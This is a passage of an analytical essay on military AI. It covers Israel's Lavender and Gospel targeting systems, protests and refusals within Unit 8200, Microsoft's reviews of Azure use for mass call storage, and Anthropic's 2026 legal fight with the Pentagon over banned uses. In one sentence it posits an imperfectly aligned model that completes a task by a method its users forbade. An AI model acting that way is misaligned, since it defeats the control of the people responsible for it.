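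Data that Human Rights Watch found in May 2024 supports part of this account. The Israeli military had apparently published it by mistake in the source code of its public evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military had used it.

From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that the estimates were dangerously inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, but for several weeks little changed. The army rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so officers had little way to learn how accurate the estimates were. Errors in the estimates produced no reports like those that drone developers in Ukraine receive within days when a weapon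 misses.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claims about Lavender in a written reply to the Guardian and called some of the claims "baseless in fact" (*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, 2024). The IDF said Lavender was "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. It denied using any AI system that identified terrorists or tried to predict who was one. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition and the army's own further restrictions.

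In its reply, the military also defended the strikes. It said that members of an organized armed group are lawful targets, whatever their rank. It said that officers had to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians, and that the law judges their decision by what they knew beforehand, not by how many people died. It also said that Hamas placed fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals and schools. According to the military, most of its bombs were precision-guided, and aircraft systems calculated where to release the others. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

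The military later told The New York Times that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. It told The Washington Post that its tools had, "if anything", reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. This is possible, since software that compares several sources can catch mistakes a tired analyst would miss.

Parts of the reply are consistent with the officers' accounts. The army acknowledged changing its rules of engagement, and it could raise its limits on civilian deaths without any change in the law because the laws of war set no maximum number. A limit of 20 deaths can also be the point at which an officer must ask a superior, while strikes below it still require a separate judgement. The officer "A." told +972 Magazine that in practice this judgement "did not exist".

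The military's claim that it does not try to predict who is a terrorist is much harder to reconcile with the evidence. The head of its AI centre had publicly described a tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". The military may have been distinguishing between a tool that suggests names and one that identifies targets, but it did not explain this in its reply.

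### Design and use

In *Expedient or Reckless*, the war crimes researcher Elliott suggests that the military described how the tools and procedures should work, while the officers described what happened in the first weeks. He calculated from air force statements that the air force struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimated that about ten military lawyers could have been reviewing targets at any one time, and thought careful review at that pace was implausible.

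By Elliott's figures, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is short for a new target but could be enough for a rocket site that lawyers had approved before the war. In a comment on the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target and that Elliott relied too readily on anonymous sources. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October who needed urgent protection, so he doubted that thousands of targets were too urgent for a slower check. Cox is right that a strike can be lawful without a lawyer's review, but Elliott's explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the official procedure and the testimony from units that skipped it.

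In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, military technology analyst Noah Sylvia separates the work of software from the choices of commanders. Software can sort intelligence and suggest a target, but people set the rules of engagement, choose the bomb and approve the strike. Sylvia concludes that failures "must be blamed solely on human choices", which is fair if those include the choices of the people who built the software.

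A person who worked with Lavender's builders told +972 Magazine that they had labelled employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers, as "Hamas operatives" in the program's training data. Lavender would then give high scores to other civilians who used their phones in similar ways. Commanders could not reliably exclude them by raising the score threshold, because their scores might be among the highest.

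Commanders decided to accept the list without examining the evidence, to attack junior militants at home with their families, and to use unguided bombs on them because, according to three officers, precise ones were too expensive. The software required none of these decisions. Before such programs, the army would have run short of targets and had to slow the bombing. The Gospel, a related program that recommended buildings to attack, removed that limit. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the Gospel and that it produced 100 a day.

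The officers who used Lavender were under strain. B., who was drafted straight after the 7 October attack, said that everyone there had lost people that day and that he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Grief can distort judgement, and a program applies the same standard to everyone. But the people who set that standard were also grieving and angry, and they lowered it when they ran out of targets.

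## Refusal in Israel and at Microsoft, 2014–2026

The officers who described Lavender to reporters had already done their work, but other members of Unit 8200 refused assignments. Many of the unit's veterans take jobs in technology companies and return to it as reservists, so protests by its members are probably the best record of how Israeli technologists have refused military work.

### The letter of 2014

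On 12 September 2014, less than three weeks after a war in Gaza ended, 43 veterans and reservists of the unit wrote to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that they "refuse to take part in actions against Palestinians". In the letter, which the Institute for Palestine Studies reprinted as *Open letter to Prime Minister Netanyahu* (2014), they objected that the unit spied on Palestinians whether or not they were involved in violence, and that Israel used the information for political persecution and to recruit collaborators.

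Six signers gave details in Ynet's *Intel troops*. N., an Arabic translator, said staff had to record any debts, serious illness or homosexuality they overheard, because Israel could use such facts to force people to become informants. N. had also watched on a screen as a strike killed a child the unit had mistaken for its target. She said pilots could sleep at night because they only followed orders, and intelligence staff because they only passed on information, so "everyone shirks responsibility". Bandura had described the same spreading of responsibility, based on experiments.

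The signers also recalled an earlier refusal. In January 2003, after an attack in Tel Aviv killed 23 people, a second lieutenant in Unit 8200 refused to pass on intelligence needed for an air strike on a building in Gaza because he feared the strike would kill civilians. The army called off the strike, then tried the officer and moved him to administrative duties. Israeli law requires soldiers to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, but the unit's instructors used the case to teach trainees that there was no such thing as a manifestly unlawful order in Unit 8200. By contrast, the 43 signers are not known to have stopped any operation, partly because few of them were on duty.

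More than 200 other veterans of the unit replied that they were "ashamed" of the signers. They said in The Forward's *IDF, Fellow Reservists Condemn Refusal Letter* that reservists should put their politics aside and that the unit had treated ethical dilemmas seriously. The army said soldiers with doubts should go to their commanders. N. had done that during the Gaza war of 2008, when she objected to an air strike on a police parade. An officer promised to pass her objection up the chain of command, but she never got an answer.

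In January 2015 the army dismissed signers of the letter from reserve service. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF dismisses unit 8200 reservists who refused to serve in Palestinian territories* reported that it dismissed all 43. Zitun's *IDF dismisses several intel reservists over refusenik letter* reported that it dismissed only some, and that few of the group had served in recent years. Dismissal was a light penalty for people who had already said they would not do the work, and they worried more about their families and careers. A friend of N.'s agreed with every word of the letter but did not sign it, for fear of harming a planned career.

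### Suspending service over the courts

Far more reservists stopped serving in 2023, for a different reason. Netanyahu's government wanted to limit the power of the courts, and many reservists thought this would end Israeli democracy. Organizers said 450 members of Military Intelligence's Special Operations Division and 200 from cyber units stopped reporting for duty in March, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Hundreds of elite IDF reservists stop showing up for duty*. Reservists in elite units often volunteer for more service than the law requires, so they could stop without disobeying an order.

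In July 2023, about 300 cyber reservists announced that they would also stop serving. According to VINnews' *300 Israeli Cyberwarfare Reservists* (2023), they did not want a "criminal government" to have sensitive hacking tools that it could misuse. They feared function creep, having accepted the tools under earlier governments but no longer trusting the people who would choose the targets. Another 904 reservists, 487 of whom reported for duty frequently according to VINnews, told the head of Military Intelligence that they were suspending their service.

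Monash Lens' *Israeli army moves to centre-stage in judicial reform controversy* counted about 10,000 reservists from all parts of the military who had joined by 22 July, including more than 500 from elite intelligence. The army could hardly dismiss them all. It threatened sanctions, but its chief of staff later appeared to offer an amnesty, according to Bob in *IDF chief calls on reservists who quit over judicial reform*.

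Michaelis and Liebermann reported in *Dissent against war grows in Israel's military* that nearly all of the protesting reservists answered their call-ups after the attack of 7 October. Oren Shvil, a leader of the protest group Brothers and Sisters in Arms, told The Media Line in *From Protest to Duty* that "we no longer lead a campaign of refusal". The group now let each person decide where the limit was.

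### The letters of 2025

Public protest returned to Unit 8200 in April 2025, three weeks after heavy Israeli air strikes ended a ceasefire. On 10 April, 970 current and former air force reservists called for a deal to free the 59 remaining hostages, even if it meant ending the war. More than 250 reservists and veterans of Unit 8200 joined the call the next day, without refusing to serve. They wrote that the war was "mainly serving political and personal interests" and that continuing it would kill hostages, soldiers and innocent people.

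The Unit 8200 letter had more than 1,000 signatures within days, hundreds of them from active reservists, according to *Thousands of Israeli reservists & veterans back Air Force letter* (Dayan, Kubovich and Peleg, 2025). About 500 technology entrepreneurs, investors and workers signed the same text in a civilian capacity.

The air force treated even this milder protest as a breach of discipline. Only about 60 of the 970 signers were active reservists, and the air force commander decided to dismiss them. Twenty-five people withdrew their names after warnings, or about four in ten of the active reservists if all 25 belonged to that group. Some of those who did not withdraw petitioned the Supreme Court, then dropped the case when the air force agreed to take them back. They had all served since 7 October, some for hundreds of days, according to Ynet's *Air Force reserve officers who called for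 an end to war*. Dayan and colleagues mention no dismissals from Unit 8200.

On 10 June 2025, 41 officers and reservists from intelligence and cyber units issued a letter they called a "notice of refusal to serve", according to Ynet's *Intelligence and cyber officers and soldiers in letter*. They accused the government of choosing "eternal war at the expense of the hostages" and objected to the killing of innocent people. Some said they would refuse publicly and others more quietly. They gave their units but not their names, which made them hard to punish, and Polskie Radio's *Israeli intelligence officers refuse Gaza duty, call war 'illegal'* (2025) reports no penalty.

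The 41 called the government's orders "clearly illegal", in effect rejecting what the unit's instructors had taught. But their legal argument was weak as they put it, because it rested partly on the government's "ulterior motives". Under the laws of war, the motive for a strike does not make it lawful or unlawful, whether the target is a rocket launcher or a family. The lieutenant of 2003 had a much stronger case because he objected to a particular strike on one building.

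### Does refusal stop in an emergency?

These protests seem to suggest that refusal disappears when an emergency begins and returns once people dispute what the war is for.

| Date | Situation | Signers | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Just after a war in Gaza | 43 | Refused work against Palestinians |
| July 2023 | Conflict over the courts | 904 in one letter, about 300 in another | Suspended voluntary service |
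| April 2025 | 18 months into the war | More than 1,000 | Called for a hostage deal but kept serving |
| June 2025 | 20 months into the war | 41 | Refused to serve |

The return to duty in October 2023 is weaker evidence for this reading than it seems. The protesters had objected to the government's plans for the courts, not to fighting Hamas, so they could go back without changing their minds. Many had also stopped only their voluntary service, whereas refusing a wartime call-up is a crime. The army had already dismissed people from the unit who objected to its work against Palestinians, so the reservists available in 2023 included fewer such objectors.

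Refusal did not stop completely in earlier emergencies either. The lieutenant refused during a Palestinian uprising, in the same month as a deadly attack on Tel Aviv. Some signers of the 2014 letter avoided duty during that summer's war by citing an exam or a trip abroad. One signer explained that commanders telephoned reservists directly, so an excuse was usually enough. People who did the same in October 2023 would not appear in any count of refusers.

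Exhaustion is another explanation for the protests of 2025, but it explains absence from reserve duty better than it explains the protest letters. In a survey reported by Ynet that spring, 41% of reservists said they had lost their jobs after long deployments. The Conversation's *Israel-Hamas war may not restore Israelis' support for military reserves* describes a decline in support for reserve service that began decades before the war. But a tired reservist could make an excuse, and would gain nothing by risking dismissal to sign a public demand for a hostage deal.

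Public opinion had also changed. By April 2025, nearly 70% of Israelis polled supported ending the war to free the hostages, so signers agreed with the majority, as American opponents of the Vietnam War did by late 1968. Even so, about 25 times as many people signed the milder letter from Unit 8200 in April as refused in June. Disagreement over the war's aims probably revived public criticism, while the law and loyalty to comrades kept most critics at work.

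Harm to Palestinians was the main reason for refusing in 2014 but a secondary one by 2025. The published passages of the 2025 letters are about hostages and the government's motives. None mentions Lavender or the limits on civilian deaths, although journalists had described both by then. The protests are therefore poor evidence that the people who worked with these tools objected to how the army checked the tools.

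### Protest and a first review at Microsoft

Some of Microsoft's American employees wanted the company to stop selling to the Israeli military, while some of its Israeli employees had served in Unit 8200 or were still reservists there.

The American campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, is named after Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. It demonstrated outside the company's annual conference as early as May 2024. In October 2024 Microsoft fired two workers who helped organize a lunchtime vigil for Palestinian refugees at its headquarters. The vigil was unauthorized, and the company said only that it had acted "in accordance with internal policy" (Biesecker, 2025, *Microsoft hit with worker protest*). One of them, data scientist Abdo Mohamed, said Microsoft was putting profit above its human rights commitments.

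Biesecker and the Associated Press then found that the Israeli military's use of AI models through Azure had risen almost 200-fold after 7 October. In February 2025, five employees stood up at a staff meeting in T-shirts that together read "Does Our Code Kill Kids, Satya?", addressed to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Security staff led them out. Microsoft said it welcomed all views if employees expressed them without disrupting business. Other employees supported Israel and said the protesters made them feel unsafe.

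Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review in May 2025, citing concerns from employees and the public. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

Microsoft acknowledged large gaps in this review. It could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. It also disclosed that it had given Israel emergency help to find hostages in the weeks after 7 October, approving some requests and refusing others. If that account is accurate, at least one check on military use remained in place during the most urgent weeks of the war, though the company did not say what it had refused.

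### A million calls an hour

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. They had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and obtained internal Microsoft documents. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of only tens of thousands of suspects. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store everyone's calls and won the support of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a meeting in late 2021. Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended for only ten minutes and that the company knew nothing of any surveillance of civilians.

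By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it had been phone calls, that would be about 36 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The actual average is lower because other army units also stored data there. The signers of 2014 had complained that the unit did not separate people involved in violence from everyone else, and with enough storage it no longer had to choose whom to record.

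Officers told the reporters that the recordings had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. Three intelligence sources said the unit had also used them to plan air strikes in Gaza. Another officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, it found "the excuse" in the stored calls. The project began almost two years before 7 October, so the war cannot explain why the unit built it. But the war made officers more eager to store calls from Gaza, because they expected the army to control the territory for a long time.

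The report also cast doubt on Microsoft's first review. According to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*, senior executives worried that some employees in Israel had concealed what they knew when reviewers questioned them. An intelligence source had told +972 Magazine that managers at the Israeli subsidiary did not get the full details, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out," because they knew that the unit had run out of storage space and that the files were audio.

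Employees in Tel Aviv could have had several reasons to say little. After 7 October, many Israelis considered helping the army a duty, and for some of these employees the customer was also their own reserve unit. Employees with Israeli security clearances may have been legally forbidden to discuss the customer's work, even with Microsoft. Some may have known nothing. These reasons call for different remedies, and Microsoft has not said publicly which applied or whether anyone concealed anything.

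### The cutoff and the rules of 2026

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August 2025 under the law firm Covington & Burling. The company dismissed four more employees after further protests at its headquarters that month, including a sit-in in the office of its president, Brad Smith. It said the employees had seriously breached company policies.

On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had not opened any of the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They used financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

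These were Microsoft's own records, so much of this evidence must already have existed during the first review. That review covered a broad question, whether the technology had harmed anyone, and relied heavily on interviews. The second checked a precise allegation, and storage records do not depend on what employees are willing to say. A company that wants to know how a military customer uses its cloud could routinely compare storage and computing use with the contract's stated purpose, without reading any files.

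The cutoff probably did little to stop the surveillance. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, and the data appears to have left the Netherlands soon after the report. Microsoft kept selling the ministry other services and protecting Israel from cyberattacks.

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left after four years. Several managers in its governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over running the subsidiary. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites the Israeli newspaper Globes, which reported that headquarters had investigated whether the subsidiary had been open about the military's use of Microsoft's systems.

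On 4 June 2026 Microsoft published its final account, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It left the findings of September unchanged and announced five measures:

1. Stricter checks before signing contracts related to national security.
2. A review of how it oversees employees with security clearances in some countries outside the United States.
3. Periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security when circumstances change, with closer checks in conflict zones.
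4. More guidance for employees on what customers may do with its products.
5. A channel called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously.

The third measure addresses a weakness in checks made only when a contract begins, which would miss a later change in use. In 2021 the defence ministry was an ordinary government customer, but two years later it was using the same services to fight a war. Microsoft did not specify, however, what would trigger a new review, who could suspend a service or how quickly. It also did not say whether Unit 8200 had used the stored calls to plan air strikes, or mention the managers who had left.

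The measure on security clearances may matter most, since Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that the inquiry examined employees' conflicting loyalties to Microsoft and the army. Microsoft promised to follow every country's clearance laws and to explain them to staff. If those laws forbid an employee to describe a military project, neither better guidance nor an anonymous reporting channel will get the facts to headquarters. Microsoft could instead refuse projects that its reviewers are not allowed to examine.

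### What moved Microsoft

The timing suggests that journalists' reporting was decisive in getting Microsoft to cut off services. Microsoft staff had protested for at least 15 months before August 2025 without ending any of the contracts. The first services went offline 50 days after the Guardian's report. By contrast, within three months of its employees' protest becoming public, Google had announced that it would give up Project Maven.

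*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), by IHRB, a British institute that studies business and human rights, concludes that outside journalism and the legal review that followed prompted Microsoft to act, not staff criticism or whistleblowing. This distinction is too sharp, because the journalists relied on leaked Microsoft documents and some of their sources came from Microsoft. Someone with access to the company's files very likely chose to leak them, which may have had more effect than any public protest. Smith did, however, thank the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company said it could not obtain itself.

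European law also mattered. Calls stored in the Netherlands and Ireland could expose Microsoft to European regulators and courts. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry had warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft's decision to put its Israeli business under Microsoft France fits this explanation. But the servers had been in Europe for years, and the legal risk did not lead Microsoft to cut off services until the facts were public. In its statements, Microsoft cites its terms of service and commitment to privacy, not European law.

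In July 2025, 60 investors added some pressure by asking Microsoft to examine how it monitored customers who misuse its AI. Their shares were worth $80 million, less than 0.003% of a company valued at over $3 trillion, so they could embarrass Microsoft but had no financial leverage over it.

The campaign did not get Microsoft to end all work with the Israeli military, and it called the investigation a sham (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation*). But its protests helped bring about the first review, whose sweeping finding of "no evidence" then made the Guardian's report far more damaging. Once Microsoft had a specific allegation to check, it was able to confirm the main facts from its own records within six weeks. As far as Microsoft's published accounts show, no employee had made such an allegation through official channels, and the employees best placed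 to do so had the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

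## AI companies and the Pentagon, 2024–2026

Microsoft could cut off part of an Israeli unit's cloud service without much fear of the Israeli government. The American companies that build large AI models faced a more powerful customer when their own government asked them to drop limits on military use. Most agreed, but Anthropic refused and is still in court.

### From bans to contracts

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company deleted those words but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) treats both changes as a retreat from earlier commitments. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's DeepMind laboratory, and James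 Manyika explained Google's change by arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments that share their values.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relaxed its rules for particular customers. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, the Pentagon's terms were less restrictive than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

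In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in its Reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. The first three held senior posts at companies that sold, or hoped to sell, to the armed forces. The Army gained advice from people it would have struggled to hire, but an executive who is also an officer has the kind of divided loyalty that Microsoft investigated among its staff in Israel.

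OpenAI won a defence contract worth up to $200 million that same month, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). By mid-July, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had contracts of the same size. Dawn quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Doug Matty, as saying AI would help "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries". No one had attacked the United States, and the stated reason for the contracts was competition with rival powers.

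### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, made it official policy to treat military AI as a race. Secretary Pete Hegseth used the word "race" in the department's AI strategy memorandum and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" (Department of War, 2026). American forces had seized Venezuela's president in a raid six days earlier, but "as if" shows that Hegseth wanted wartime standards whether or not the country was at war.

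Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he gave no evidence for this and did not define alignment. In AI research, the word means getting a system to do what the people responsible for it intend. An imperfectly aligned model might, for example, complete a task by a method its users had forbidden. Elsewhere in the memorandum, "aligned with" means consistent with, as in consistent with the president's AI plan, so Hegseth may have meant that offices need not agree on everything before they act. The research meaning is more likely, because the sentence is about the dangers of adopting AI quickly.

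He also applied it to every project at once. In the simple model of testing time, the right amount of testing depends on how much harm a fault would do. The strategy covers GenAI.mil, a platform that gives about three million staff access to commercial models, where many faults would only spoil a draft letter. It also covers Agent Network, a project to build AI agents for warfare "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A fault in a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, can kill the wrong people.

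Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, along with security approvals and slow hiring. In a speech three days later, he said that such barriers were "now treated as operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Delay can be an operational risk, as the late software fix for the Patriot battery at Dhahran showed. But testing also prevents operational risks by finding faults, and Hegseth counted only the risks from delay.

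A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was responsible for setting it up. Many of the Pentagon's safeguards are its own rules, not statutes, including its directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Hegseth did not mention that directive, so it is unclear whether the board could waive it.

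Officials also had to measure how quickly projects deployed AI, how much people used it and what effect it had on missions. The unclassified text requires a benchmark for "model objectivity", because Hegseth wanted models without "ideological 'tuning'", but it includes no measure of accidents or civilian deaths. New commercial models were to be in use within 30 days of their public release, which left little time to test each one.

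Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. The department was also to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The law firm Holland & Knight warned contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that this would conflict with common commercial safety guardrails and might force them to build separate products for the military.

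Part of the strategy addresses a real problem. A year-long approval leaves soldiers with an outdated model, which may well make more mistakes than its successor, and Ukraine benefited greatly from approving drones faster. But Ukraine was under attack, and many of its new weapons went straight to units that could report faults within days. Hegseth wanted feedback that fast too, though an office in Washington testing war-planning software has no comparable source.

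### The two uses Anthropic refused

The dispute with Anthropic began before the memorandum. In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This resembles David Parnas's objection to the missile shield, and it might not apply to a better model. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables practices that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better engineering might prevent the excess collection, but whether the law is adequate is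 a legal judgement, on which a software company has no special authority.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he will label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or may use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. |
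| 26 February | Amodei says Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. |
| 27 February, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. |
| 27 February, about an hour later | Hegseth bars military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates the company a supply chain risk. |
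| 4 March | Michael e-mails Amodei about draft contract language: "I think we are very close here." |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts. |

The president acted more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. Agencies that were not involved in the dispute, including the Treasury and NASA, then began ending their use of Claude.

Michael, who had led the negotiations, also wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that it had asked for a role in approving military decisions. The second claim referred to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. If that account is accurate, his objection was reasonable, because an officer in the middle of an attack cannot wait for a company to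 grant an exception.

Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the raid in Venezuela. Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and each law sent the case to a different court.

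| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation set aside | Designation in force; request for a rehearing pending |

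In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. By then the government had largely dropped its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days earlier. An essential supplier can also be a risk if the government distrusts it, but Michael's friendly e-mail of 4 March is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. MeriTalk noted that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

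The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious from the start. On 8 April, during the war with Iran, it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. In the reasoning quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing how the department obtained vital technology "during an active military conflict".

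Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the September ruling. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law covers anyone who could "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber".

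That answer applies to every AI supplier, since all of them train new versions. The main protection against a manipulated update is testing it before use. The department and its cloud providers did this with each new Claude model, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. Hegseth had told officials in January to eliminate blockers, including testing.

The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The ultimatum of 24 February supports this, because Hegseth made the threat conditional on that term alone. But a contract dispute does not explain why contractors had to give up unrelated business with Anthropic, or why civilian agencies dropped Claude. Lin was also ruling on those wider measures, so both courts may be right about the actions they each reviewed.

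Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was aimed at subversion and deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being declared a national security threat. The ruling makes refusal riskier than it was before 2026, when a company that turned down a military contract expected to lose only the contract.

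Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

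The government also kept working with Anthropic where it had no good substitute. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports cited in Lin's order said the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it within weeks, while the department was defending the designation in court.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI signed an agreement to deploy its models on the military's classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI said the contract had stronger safeguards than Anthropic's original one. The models would run only in the cloud, not on weapons or other equipment in the field. OpenAI would keep its own safety software running, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. The company named three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance,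 directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

If OpenAI can keep these controls, they are better than a bare promise, which was all Anthropic had. But within days the company had to revise the surveillance terms after criticism. The new wording, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026), bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it also covers personal data that the government buys from companies. Altman said that the NSA and other intelligence agencies could not use the service without a further contract change.

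A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the word "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card". Anthropic had worried about this gap, fearing that Claude would collect more about Americans than the user intended. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army whose political group is partly funded by Anthropic, did not believe that OpenAI's contract contained the ban on use by the NSA. OpenAI has not published the full contract, so outsiders cannot check.

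Google agreed to classified work in late April. On the morning of 1 May, the Pentagon named seven companies with such agreements. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) lists them as Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, the start-up Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Barnes's *Pentagon Makes Deals With A.I. Companies to Expand Classified Work* (2026) reports that, according to the department, all of them had accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI's restrictions are compatible with that term only if the department reads them as describing what is already unlawful, or if OpenAI's contract contains an exception.

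### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract records obtained through a lawsuit, mostly concerning the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Besides supplying software, all four companies had promised to advise the Pentagon on AI strategy, join its simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. All four contracts mention refining models for areas such as "autonomous systems". This shows how close Anthropic already was to weapons work, though it does not contradict the company's later position, because an autonomous system can be a supply truck rather than a weapon.

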